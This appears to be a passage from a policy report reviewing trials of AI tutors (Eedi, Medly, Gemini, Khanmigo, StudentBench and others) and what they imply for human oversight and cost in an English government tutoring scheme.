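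The trial may also be too short. Eedi had earlier commissioned a trial of its whole platform, rather than the AI tutor. Eedi (2025) reported that independent researchers had studied 2,901 pupils aged 11 and 12 in 20 schools in the first year. According to Barton, the trial found no clear difference after six months, an effect size of 0.17 after a year, and 0.46 after 18 months. Eedi gives the final figure as 0.30 after two years, although most of the comparison schools were using other maths software. If the benefits of an AI tutor appear as slowly, a trial of about 12 weeks could miss them.

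Barton also described another trial of the platform, which found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In that trial, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in the classroom, and most just set homework and did nothing more. Since Acland-Hood expects pupils to use the government's tools mainly for homework, the DfE should consider this result as well as the better one.

Eedi first promised to publish results from the 2026 AI trial in the summer, then by September or the start of the new school year. As of early December, it does not appear to have published any. Analysis often takes longer than researchers expect, so the delay is not evidence of a bad result.

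A third trial of Eedi's AI tutor is under way in the 2026–27 school year. The AI starts a conversation when a pupil gets a question wrong, and a human tutor joins only if the pupil asks for help. As far as the published plan shows, nobody approves the AI's messages. J-PAL, a research centre that supports randomised trials on poverty, described a study of about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes in *Bridging the Gap*. The plan has since grown to about 15,000 pupils in Years 7 to 9 at 28 schools, as registered in *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026).

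This trial is the closest of Eedi's trials to what the government seems to have in mind, and it will measure the effect on low-income pupils separately. But it depends on pupils knowing when they need help from a person, which is a lot to expect of a 12-year-old who has just misunderstood an explanation.

The researchers are comparing year groups that use Eedi with year groups that do not. This measures the effect of the whole platform, so even a good result will be hard to attribute to the AI conversations. The platform had an effect size of 0.17 after a year in the earlier trial. If the new trial finds a similar effect, the AI conversations may have added nothing.

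Pupils will use Eedi until the end of June 2027. The study's registered end date is December 2027, which is also when the government wants its tools available nationally, so officials may have to decide on the rules for human oversight before they know how well this version worked. Eedi has also announced a trial in the United States with Imagine Learning, an American education company.

### When the AI advises the tutor

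The roles can also be reversed, with a human tutor leading the session and the AI advising. The best-known test of this was a 2024 randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford. Leswell, writing for the Chartered College of Teaching, reports that about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils took part. Pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic if their tutor had the tool. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

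The SCALE Initiative puts the number of pupils in the Tutor CoPilot trial at 1,000. It says the tool gives the tutor three possible replies to a pupil, and the tutor can pick one, edit it or ask for more. Tutors with the tool were ten percentage points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, while tutors without it relied more on general encouragement. This fits Groot's explanation for the LearnLM results, since in both trials the AI seems to have led to more questions and fewer quick fixes.

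The two arrangements are very similar in practice. LearnLM writes one draft and Tutor CoPilot writes three, but a person decides what the child sees in both cases, so Morris would have his educator in the loop. The main difference is whether the tutor starts from the AI's reply or from their own idea of what to say, though a tired tutor might well accept the first suggestion from either system.

The gains from Tutor CoPilot were largest, at nine points, for pupils whose tutors had lower ratings. Good tutors were hard to find for the National Tutoring Programme, so a new scheme might have to rely on less experienced people. AI advice might help them more than it would help the expert teachers in Eedi's trials, but they might also be worse at noticing bad advice. The Eedi trials cannot show how serious that problem would be, because every supervisor in the 2025 trial was a qualified teacher.

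### Dividing the work between tutors and AI

Tutors can also leave routine teaching to software and spend their time on the pupils who need a person. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this approach with 635 pupils, mostly aged 10 to 14, at an American school. In the autumn, the pupils practised maths alone on IXL, a program that chooses questions to suit each pupil. In the spring, university students joined them by video twice a week.

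Pupils with below-average test scores had a tutor who came to check on them. Each of these tutors had about four pupils and roughly seven and a half minutes for each one per session. The stronger pupils had to ask for help, and each of their tutors had about ten pupils.

Compared with the autumn, time spent working rose by 25% and growth on a standard test by 61%. These figures come from pupils near the dividing line between the two groups, who were similar enough to compare. Weaker pupils seemed to benefit more from a tutor who came to them, but this could have been chance. The study was not a randomised trial, and other things may have changed at the school between autumn and spring. IXL is a practice program rather than a chatbot, so there were no AI messages of the kind that worry the association.

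Gurung and colleagues also cite a year-long randomised trial in which each tutor had four pupils and taught two in person while the other two used software, with the pairs swapping every day. The effect size was 0.23, close to the 0.26 in a separate trial where pupils had a tutor every day, and the cost was 30% lower. This is better evidence than the IXL study, and it suggests a compromise for England in which pupils would use the AI alone some of the time but regularly see a tutor who knew them.

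Human support does not always help much. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reported on a Stanford study in which human tutors encouraged children to use an AI reading tutor. The children used it for only one to four minutes more per week, and many never logged on. According to NSSA, their reading did not improve.

NSSA's brief ranks tutoring models by the strength of their evidence. It puts human tutoring with AI support first among those that use AI, and describes the effectiveness of AI on its own as unknown. Groot and Tom Hooper of Third Space Learning, who both have AI tutors to promote, were among those who contributed to the brief through interviews, reviews or shared material, so it probably takes account of the industry's view. The research is growing quickly. SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies in November that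 could show cause and effect, up from 20 in March, but still called the evidence "sparse".

The Stanford reading study suggests that the association's request for an educator in the loop should cover more than checking what the AI writes. A tutor who approves messages can help only pupils who open the program. For homework, the government may get more from paying someone to check during the week which pupils have not logged in and ask them why.

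## Trials in which pupils used AI tutors without a tutor reading along

Four trials published in 2026 are closer to the government's plan than Eedi's trials are, because students used the AI without anyone approving its messages. The results differ widely, with GCSE science pupils in England gaining 0.33 standard deviations and students at an American university losing 0.37. Both figures are less reliable than they look. The trials are more informative about how students behave. Many hardly used the AI tutor, and in one trial the pupils who were already good at maths gained the most.

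### Medly in GCSE science

Only one of the four trials was English, and it tested Medly, a product of one of the government's eight suppliers. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues reported the results in September 2026 in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*. 929 pupils in Years 9 and 10 took a test on one topic they had already studied in class, such as electrolysis or the structure of the atom. A computer then assigned each pupil at random to Medly or to ordinary revision.

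The Medly group did one set activity of about 30 minutes each week for four weeks. Pupils using Medly write answers to exam-style questions, and the software marks the answers against the exam board's criteria and makes the next question easier or harder. The other pupils were to revise the same topic for the same length of time, using anything except Medly.

At the end, 644 pupils took a second test. Adjusted for scores on the first test, the average mark out of 35 was 13.95 in the Medly group and 11.39 in the other group, an effect size of 0.33 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48). The effect was positive in physics, chemistry and biology.

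This is a good gain for two hours of revision. The comparison was realistic, since some of the other pupils used established revision software such as Sparx Science. But the result covers only one topic. A pupil can get much better at electrolysis without moving up a GCSE grade, so it would be misleading to convert 0.33 into months of progress and compare it with the government's five-month figure for human tutors.

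The test also resembled what the Medly group had been practising. It had five questions worth 35 marks in total, and these pupils had spent a month writing answers for a mark scheme. The questions were new to them, but a pupil who had revised from BBC Bitesize might have known just as much science and been worse at setting it out. Setting out answers well is useful in a GCSE exam, but teaching pupils to do it is only part of a tutor's job.

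An AI marked the answers, and class teachers checked the marks and could change them. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that this is no substitute for independent markers who don't know which group each pupil was in.

The drop-out rate is a bigger problem. In the Medly group, 27.7% of pupils missed the second test, compared with 33.2% of the others (30.7% overall). If the Medly group had lost pupils at the higher rate, about 25 fewer would have taken the test. In the worst case, those 25 were its highest scorers, and leaving them out would cut the effect to a little under 0.2. So the unequal drop-out probably can't explain the whole result. But the two groups may also have lost different kinds of pupils. If weaker pupils gave up on Medly while stronger ones got bored with ordinary revision, the true effect could be smaller still.

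Medly commissioned and paid for the study by WhatWorked Education, which had earlier evaluated Eedi's platform, and provided access to schools already using its product. The researchers report no other connection with the company, and their own system assigned the pupils to groups, so Medly could not have picked the keenest ones. However, they thank Medly for "the opportunity to publish the results", which suggests that the company had some say in whether they were published. Nobody outside the industry knows how many companies have commissioned a trial, disliked the result and kept it private.

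### What the Medly trial found for disadvantaged pupils

The researchers identified Pupil Premium pupils by their eligibility for free school meals. The effect was 0.28 for these pupils (interval −0.04 to 0.59) and 0.35 for the other pupils (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

The trial had too few disadvantaged pupils to show that Medly did not help them, even though the first interval includes zero, or that it helped both groups about equally, even though the two averages are similar. Harrison and colleagues also estimated the difference between the two groups' gains directly, and the interval extends more than two marks in one direction and more than three in the other. The average gain from Medly was only 2.6 marks, so it might have done almost nothing for disadvantaged pupils, or twice as much for them as for their classmates.

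A trial like this would need about 8,500 pupils, roughly 13 times as many, to detect a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between the two groups. The minimum for the eight suppliers' first partner schools combined is 4,000 pupils. A larger share of disadvantaged pupils would help, but no single supplier's pilot is likely to answer the question.

### Gemini in teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Teachers had the largest role in a trial at 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The researchers randomly chose half of 48 maths classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The pupils were at least 13, and their accounts allowed only Guided Learning, a mode in which Gemini mostly asks questions and gives hints.

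Before each lesson, the teacher was to decide what pupils should learn and write the first prompts for them to type. In the lesson, the teacher introduced the topic and put pupils in pairs, with one typing and the other taking notes. The teacher then walked around, helped pairs who were struggling to word their questions, and led a class discussion at the end. Each school also had a field monitor, which few English schools would have, to charge the tablets and fix technical problems.

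The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the other classes, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. A separate company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini. The Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funded the work.

Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. That is correct by Google's benchmark, which is typical yearly progress in low- and middle-income countries, where pupils' scores rise slowly. On the Education Endowment Foundation's scale, an effect size of 0.26 is about three months of extra learning.

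This is the strongest evidence of the four that a whole class can learn from an AI tutor without anyone approving its messages. But the other classes had ordinary lessons, without pair work around a tablet or specially planned discussion, so the trial doesn't show how much Gemini contributed and how much the teachers did. Google describes the teachers' part as just as essential as Gemini's. The trial had Carl Morris's educator in the loop in the sense that a teacher took part in the lesson, but nobody read every message.

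### A tutor that Tennessee pupils seldom used

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the largest and longest of the trials, which covered 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. The pupils, mostly aged 11 to 14, were behind in maths and already had daily catch-up sessions in groups of about four to eight, led by a teacher or specialist. In randomly chosen year groups, these sessions switched to Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. The other year groups kept their usual sessions, which often included different maths software. Public and charitable funders paid for the research.

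On average, pupils in the chosen year groups gained 0.06 standard deviations more each year than the other pupils. In the second year, the difference was about 0.08. These figures include pupils who had left the catch-up sessions, often because their maths had improved. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the estimated gain is 0.14.

Khan emphasizes the 0.14 figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He founded Khan Academy, so he has an interest in the higher figure, but it is a reasonable estimate of what regular use achieves. It is less than half the average for human tutoring in trials, and the AI may not have contributed to it, since earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains per hour of practice.

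The reason may be that pupils rarely talked to Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful.

Even when pupils did write, the conversation often had little substance. Of the messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and another 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Some of the bare answers may have been good work, since "48" is a complete answer to "what is 6 times 8?"

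In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, but pupils did not detectably use it more. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for keen students who wanted a good tutor, but that most students did not use it that way.

The Tennessee result is still somewhat encouraging for the government. The software cost about $15 per pupil per year, because schools were already paying the adults who ran the sessions. The gain was about the same size as the clearest one from England's National Tutoring Programme (0.063 in primary maths), where a course of tutoring cost the government about £180. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that well-organised computer practice is a cheap way to get a small improvement. The result is weaker support for paying extra to add a chatbot to the exercises.

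### Lower grades at an American university

The worst result came from the University of Maryland in October. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their course websites. They selected the course materials it could use and decided whether it should guide students or simply answer them. They could later review the kinds of questions students asked, but no staff took part in the chats.

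In sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for this was weaker. Participation in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions was also 0.90 standard deviations lower.

These effects are very large for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the assistant harmed only its users, their scores would have to have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. One or two chats before an exam are very unlikely to cause a drop that large.

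The harm could have happened in some other way, such as an official AI assistant making students feel free to use ChatGPT for their coursework. But there were only 30 instructors, and final grades depend partly on who does the grading, so a few strict markers in one group could have produced much of the difference. The result is weak evidence that AI tutors lower grades.

The assistant barely worked as a tutor, because it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. Under the DfE's safety standards, a tool for schools should start with hints. In November, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result for AI tools that university instructors had designed themselves, in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*.

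The tutors might find the university's decision to run the trial more useful than the trial's result. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost asked for a study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. The Tutors' Association asked the DfE for much the same thing in June.

### Will pupils use the tools at home?

The Tennessee pupils had a device, a set time and a teacher nearby, but most still ignored the AI tutor most of the time. Pupils doing homework at home have less to keep them working.

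In Stanford's trials of an AI reading tutor, younger children used it for an average of two to five minutes a week instead of the intended hour, split into two sessions, according to LA School Report. NSSA reports that between 40% and 47% of the children who worked independently never used it at all. If the 450,000 pupils in the government's plan behaved the same way, around 200,000 of them would never use their tutor. Teenagers with GCSEs coming up may be more motivated than young children, or they may avoid the work more.

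In Google's trial, 69% of pupils used Gemini for at least the intended 12 hours, and classes averaged about 15 hours. Pupils didn't need much willpower, because their teachers had made Gemini part of the lesson.

Teachers can also help from a distance by setting specific work. Barshay describes an AI maths tutor called Goblins, which schools in Arizona gave to 6,000 pupils, with teachers choosing the problems. Half the pupils did at least two problems a week, which is unusually good for educational software, though only 6% used Goblins for at least half an hour a week. Pupils who did more problems scored higher in maths, but keen pupils might have scored higher without it.

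Low use also makes pupils' messages easier for a teacher to check, although it reduces the benefit of the tutor. In the second year of the Tennessee trial, pupils sent an average of three to four messages on each day they practised. A teacher with a group of eight would have had fewer than 30 to read in a session, about one a minute. A teacher could probably have kept up with a group this small, unlike the full class that worried John Nichols.

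### Do pupils let the AI think for them?

Bridget Phillipson told MPs she wanted to avoid "cognitive offloading". Much of the concern about it goes back to an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*. One group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that gave hints and drew on advice from teachers, and a third with only a textbook and notes. According to Oreopoulos and Low, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems but then did worse in an exam without it. The version with hints avoided this harm.

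The DfE's standards require something like the second version. There is some evidence that this design works as intended with pupils in school. In Sierra Leone, pupils were mainly looking for direct answers in only 5% of the conversation, and Gemini gave solutions in 2% of its messages. However, one of Google's own models classified the exchanges, and the pupils were sitting in pairs with a teacher walking past. In Tennessee, 12.6% of messages were like "idk" or "what's the answer".

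Hints can also hold pupils back by taking time away from the next problem. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district to either AI help or the ordinary help in a maths program. The AI group worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. The best sign of lasting learning, in a test a week later, came when the AI was part of a program that made pupils master one exercise before starting the next, though that gain was only marginally significant.

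Stricter rules on using AI tutors don't always help older students. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke tested an AI tutor with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Students who could use it from the start did 0.21 standard deviations better than those who first had to read on their own.

Teaching students how to use AI has had mixed results. In Chile, Gallegos found that guidance on using a course assistant to learn raised exam results by 0.21 standard deviations. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial in which 572 students in Nottingham studied Esperanto for about half an hour. Students given ChatGPT did no better in the test than those without it, whether or not they were also given written guidance, and they attempted fewer practice questions.

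The DfE's preference for hints seems sensible for 14-year-olds, but the case for its stricter rules, such as not showing complete worked examples by default, is much less clear. Rules for the government's tools also cannot stop a pupil who wants a quick answer from opening ChatGPT in another tab, though an adult in the room might.

### Do weaker pupils gain less?

In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with higher scores gained more from using Gemini. For every standard deviation by which a pupil's starting score was higher, the gain was 0.195 larger (interval 0.07 to 0.32). On that pattern, a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below average about 0.06. Google acknowledges this, and says that new educational technology often widens gaps, that better AI won't fix the problem by itself, and that motivation and weak reading or computer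 skills may be causes.

The evidence from the other trials is less clear. The pupils in Tennessee were all behind in maths but still gained a little. Oreopoulos and Low found no sign that some kinds of pupils gained more than others, but they could have detected only large differences. They also cite research in which weaker pupils learned less per hour on Khan Academy. At Maryland, the estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university, but this estimate has the same problems as the overall result.

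Disadvantaged pupils in England get lower results on average than their classmates, so on average they will gain less from a tool that works best for pupils who are already doing well. Assuming they start half a standard deviation behind and the Sierra Leone pattern holds in England, the gap would grow by about 0.1 standard deviations if everyone used the tool. If only disadvantaged pupils used it, the gap would shrink, but most of the gain would go to the higher achievers among them.

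This qualifies the association's unease about aiming the scheme at disadvantaged pupils. Giving these pupils the tools first is probably better for equality than giving everyone the tools at once. The bigger danger is that the average result hides the lowest attainers, who do not benefit. The government could check for this by publishing separate results for disadvantaged pupils with low, middle and high prior attainment.

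### Why the trials don't settle the argument about oversight

Each of the four research teams gave the AI to one group of students and withheld it from another, but none randomly varied how closely adults supervised the students.

| Trial | Adults' part while students used the AI | What the other group did | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues (Medly) | Mostly unknown | Ordinary revision | 0.33, on one topic |
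| Google (Gemini) | Teacher led the lesson and walked round the class | Ordinary lessons | 0.26, in maths |
| Oreopoulos and Low (Khanmigo) | Teacher or specialist ran a small group | Usual catch-up sessions | 0.06 to 0.08 per year, in maths |
| Liu and colleagues (university assistant) | Instructors set it up but took no part in chats | The same or similar courses | −0.37, in final grades |

The two trials with a teacher in the room found gains and the one without found losses, which a supporter of the tutors could cite. But the trials also differed in subject, country, length, software and type of test, any of which could matter more than who was in the room. Tennessee had far more adults per pupil than Sierra Leone and a smaller gain. Medly had the largest effect, possibly with the least supervision, though the amount is unknown because only six of the 39 teacher surveys came back. Four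 of those teachers had used Medly in lessons and two had set it as homework.

The trials cannot show whether pupils would have learned more with an educator taking part, or less if the teachers had left, or whether an hour of an adult's time is better spent reading messages, walking round a classroom or contacting pupils who haven't logged in. The government therefore cannot cite Medly's result as proof that unsupervised homework is fine, nor can the association use Maryland's to prove it harmful.

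A few experiments have varied adult support in other ways. In the Stanford reading trials, encouragement from human tutors did not improve the children's reading. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 Indian boarding schools that all had Khan Academy, and found that stronger support in school raised both use and learning. Khan Academy was used there as practice software rather than as an AI tutor, but pupils can ignore either one. The results may differ because an adult who is there every week can make a program part of the routine, while one who only encourages children from outside has less influence.

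The government's pilots could test this directly. A supplier with four partner schools could randomly assign half of the classes to use the tool at home and half to use it in a staffed after-school homework club. Both groups would use the same software, so a difference in results would show what the club added. This would cost little more than the testing schools are already going to do.

### Three English trials in 2027

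In June, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) opened a £2.5 million fund for research on how AI affects pupils' learning (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*). The EEF wanted to know whether pupils are handing over tasks such as recalling, planning and reasoning to AI, and how this affects disadvantaged pupils in particular. On 27 November, it announced three randomised trials of pupils using AI in England, planned for spring and summer 2027, and invited schools to sign up.

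- The research company Verian will test Gemini's Guided Learning mode for maths homework with Year 9 pupils over six weeks. The other pupils will have their usual homework support. Everyone will then take a test in class. Verian wants up to 51 schools.
- The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, will study Year 10 science revision in up to 63 schools. It will compare the guided and standard modes of Gemini or Microsoft Copilot with revision without AI. Pupils will take a test without help one to two weeks after a revision session.
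- A team from the University of Leeds, University College London and the National Centre for Social Research will study Year 9 biology in up to 20 schools. It will compare learning with AI tools to learning without them. The researchers will test pupils again about three weeks later. They will also study how well pupils judge when to leave a task to the AI.

The Verian trial is the most relevant to the tutors' concerns, because Susan Acland-Hood expects pupils to use the government's tools mainly for homework. It uses the same Gemini feature as the Sierra Leone trial, but without a teacher leading the session. If the gain seen in Sierra Leone disappears, that would strongly suggest that the teachers there mattered, but the two countries differ in too many ways for it to prove this. Many of the comparison pupils will probably use AI for homework too, since the EEF cites a survey in which two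 thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds used it to support their learning. That would make the comparison less clean but more useful to the government, which needs to know whether a guided tool is better than what pupils already do.

The Behavioural Insights Team's trial should provide better evidence on offloading because it includes both a guided AI and an ordinary one. But a single revision session is too short to show whether pupils keep using the guided version once the novelty wears off.

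None of the three trials will test the eight suppliers' products, and the announcement doesn't mention comparing different levels of human oversight. The last pupils may take their tests in July 2027, and the EEF gave no publication date, so the results will probably come too late to influence the specification for any national contract that year. Officials could include a clause that lets the government change how the tools work, or how closely schools must supervise them, once the results are published.

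## Direct comparisons of AI tutors and human tutors

Two studies published since September 2026 compare AI tutors directly with human ones, and their headlines contradict each other. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) found AI as good as expert human tutors at preparing students for an American admissions test. On 1 December, Cambridge University Press & Assessment reported in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Both findings could be true, but neither shows the government whether a child using an AI tutor needs an adult involved.

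### Two Cambridge studies of maths tutoring

Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the University of Cambridge's publishing and exams business, owns the OCR exam board and sells teaching materials to schools, so it competes with Pearson, one of the suppliers in the government's programme. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reported that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers also warned that the evidence base for AI tutors was "lacking", even though the government plans to give these tutors to disadvantaged pupils.

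An AI tutor can be accurate and still give poor feedback. Suppose a pupil adds 1/3 and 1/4 and gets 2/7. If the AI tutor replies only that the answer is 7/12, it is correct, but she doesn't learn what she did wrong. A good tutor would see that she had added the numerators and denominators separately, and might ask how the total could be smaller than the 1/3 she started with.

"Less effective" could mean that learners did worse in a later test, or that experts judged the AI's teaching to be worse. The headline finding does not show which is meant, how many learners took part or which version of the AI model was used. On its own, it is better read as a warning about feedback than as a measure of how far AI tutors in general lag behind human tutors.

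A separate study by the university's Faculty of Education was in the news the same week, and the two are easy to confuse. Ennion (2025), in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*, described its design before she had any results. About 150 students at an English sixth-form college tried up to eight maths questions, all meant to be too hard for their expected A-level standard. She randomly assigned each student to get help from a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo called Tutor Me, or the internet.

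According to a story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, republished in 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), students with the teacher solved the most questions. Those with the AI reported putting more effort into the second half of the task than those with the teacher did. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the students who had only a search engine. These percentages fit groups of about 50, which would mean roughly ten stressed students in the AI group and three in the teacher group, a difference that could be due to chance.

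The number of questions solved is also a poor measure of learning, because the students had help while solving them. A better hint gets a student to the answer sooner, but the student may be just as stuck on the next problem a week later. Ennion's grant paid for "a human teacher", so the human results may depend on the skill of one person. She had finished collecting data by August 2025, which makes the AI tutor at least 16 months old.

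### How StudentBench worked

StudentBench comes from Handshake AI, part of an American company that runs a careers platform for students. Handshake AI paid for the research, but it has published the data and code, so other researchers can check the results.

The test was modelled on the GRE, which many American universities use to select graduate students. It has a quantitative section on maths and a verbal section on reading and vocabulary. Students took a 27-question test in one section, spent five minutes reviewing their mistakes, and had an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated educational videos. They then took a second test without help. Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for both tests, so the AI models could not have seen them in training.

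The human tutors taught by video call, while the AI tutors used typed chat. Both were told which questions the student had got wrong, and neither was shown the second test. Northcutt and colleagues tested 13 AI tutors in each section, using models ranging from small, cheap ones to some of the most expensive, and gave them only brief teaching instructions. No person checked the AI tutors' messages.

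The AI-tutored students gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), or about one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than the human-tutored students (90% interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more).

### What "equivalent" means

If an ordinary statistical test finds no difference between AI and human tutors, the two may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to tell them apart. A trial with six students would almost never find a difference, but that would not show that AI is as good as a human tutor.

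In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore, and check whether the whole range of plausible differences fits inside it. In StudentBench the margin was 4.09 points either way, or about one question out of 27. The range of plausible differences, −2.18 to 1.03 points, was well within that margin, so the researchers could call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent.

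The researchers could rule out a difference large enough to matter between AI and human tutors for both sections combined and for the quantitative section, but not for the verbal one. On average, the human tutors did better than the AI tutors as a whole in all three verbal topics, though this doesn't prove that AI is worse at verbal tutoring.

The margin was generous. It equals a quarter of a standard deviation of the students' gains, close to the entire effect of Gemini in Sierra Leone. It is also about 60% of the human tutors' benefit over the videos, so an AI tutor could in principle have passed with well under half that benefit. The actual result was better, with the AI tutors providing about two thirds of the human tutors' benefit even at the bottom of the interval.

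StudentBench had transcripts of 1,971 AI sessions but only 135 human ones. After adjusting for students who shared a tutor, the comparison had just 1.59 degrees of freedom, a rough measure of how much independent information the estimate of uncertainty rests on. A figure this low usually means that a few tutors taught most of the sessions. If two of them were unusually gifted, or taught poorly that summer, the comparison would change. StudentBench is therefore good evidence that AI tutors can teach this material, but weaker evidence that they match human tutors in general.

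Northcutt and colleagues also point out that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of the seven topics. But a different AI led in each topic, and the best of 13 AIs will often beat an average partly by luck.

### How much cheaper is an AI tutor?

In StudentBench, each percentage point that students gained cost $4.81 with a human tutor and about half a cent with one AI tutor, a 918-fold difference. The AI tutor was Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small Google model that anyone can download. An hour-long session with it cost about 6.7 cents, or roughly 5p.

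The figure for human tutors assumes $75 an hour, a rate one American test-preparation company published in 2018. The figure for the AI tutor covers only the computing needed to run the model, not building the software, checking it, supporting schools or dealing with safeguarding alerts.

The published figures imply that Gemma's students gained about 13 points and the human tutors' students nearly 16, before any adjustment for starting scores. The researchers ran a separate equivalence test for each AI tutor without correcting for the number of tests. Six AI tutors passed, including Gemma, which passed narrowly.

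Schools will pay more than 5p an hour. Third Space Learning's *AI Tutoring* advertises its AI maths tutor from £3,500 a year. At Gemma's price, that would cover the computing for about 70,000 sessions, or more than 200 for each pupil in a school of 300. Spoken tutoring costs more to run than typed chat, but most of the price must be for things other than computing.

With a model as cheap as Gemma, nearly all the cost of supervised AI tutoring is the adult's time. The table uses the average hourly rate of the tutors in Eedi's 2025 trial, £35.29, and adds 5p for the AI.

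| Arrangement | Cost per pupil per hour | Compared with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor, one to one | £35.29 | – |
| AI, one adult for 5 pupils | £7.11 | 5 times cheaper |
| AI, one adult for 15 pupils | £2.40 | 15 times cheaper |
| AI, one adult for 30 pupils | £1.23 | 29 times cheaper |
| AI alone | £0.05 | About 700 times cheaper |

AI tutoring is much cheaper than a private tutor, even with one adult for every five pupils. But even with one adult for every 30, the adult accounts for 96% of the cost, so a government that had already chosen a cheap model could save much more only by cutting the adult's time.

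Suppliers can also make the cost of the supervising adult hard to see. FutureEd's *From the Field*, an article from a think tank at Georgetown University, describes a subscription to LearnLM that includes the supervising tutors, "eliminating the cost of human labor for districts altogether". Districts would still pay for those tutors through the subscription.

### Why the results might differ

The subject does not explain the disagreement. The Cambridge finding was about maths, which is where the AI tutors in StudentBench did best.

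The AI model might explain some of the differences between studies, since a weak or old one could lower a study's results. But StudentBench suggests that model strength matters less than one might expect. Gemma did about as well as much larger models, and GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21 a session without producing the largest gains.

A more likely explanation is what the researchers measured. In a second part of StudentBench, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by different AI models. Some models that did badly on these and other measures of teaching quality still matched human tutors on learning gains. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies helped. Maths students who got faster replies sent more messages, and those who sent more messages solved more practice problems and learned more, but this does not prove that speed was the cause.

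If the Cambridge researchers judged the quality of the AI's feedback, they could have rated it below a human tutor's even if students would have learned just as much from either. Better feedback might still matter over a longer period. A student who gains two marks from an hour's practice may also have a misconception that causes trouble for the rest of the year if nobody corrects it.

The quality of an AI tutor's feedback can also depend on whether a person checks its output. One tutor in Eedi's 2025 trial told Eedi that the AI gave "the kind of feedback I would like to give if I had more time", but a qualified teacher was removing the AI's worst questions.

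Motivation is the other big difference. Handshake AI invited about 70,000 students, and 2,383 ended up in the analysis. They were volunteers whom Handshake AI paid. The researchers also excluded people who made little effort, rushed their answers, kept switching to other browser tabs or did not finish. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how well AI can teach someone who is trying to learn, but it removes the people who would be hardest for an AI tutor to help.

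### What this means for a 14-year-old who is behind

All the participants in StudentBench were adults, most aged 18 to 23. They had reached university, and many had probably learned the maths at school and needed reminding of it. An hour of quick practice may be much less useful to a Year 9 pupil who never understood fractions and needs to learn them for the first time.

She may also be worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. Students in StudentBench could dispute the AI's answers to its own practice problems. With the small model GPT-5.4 mini, they disputed its answers to about 11% of the maths problems they answered. Some of these complaints were probably mistaken. A graduate applicant has the confidence to argue with a computer, but a 14-year-old who expects to be wrong might accept its answer.

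A pupil may also refuse to use an AI tutor. In *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, an American mother recalls that her son never gave Amira, an AI reading tutor, a chance. A human tutor who had driven to the house would have been harder to refuse.

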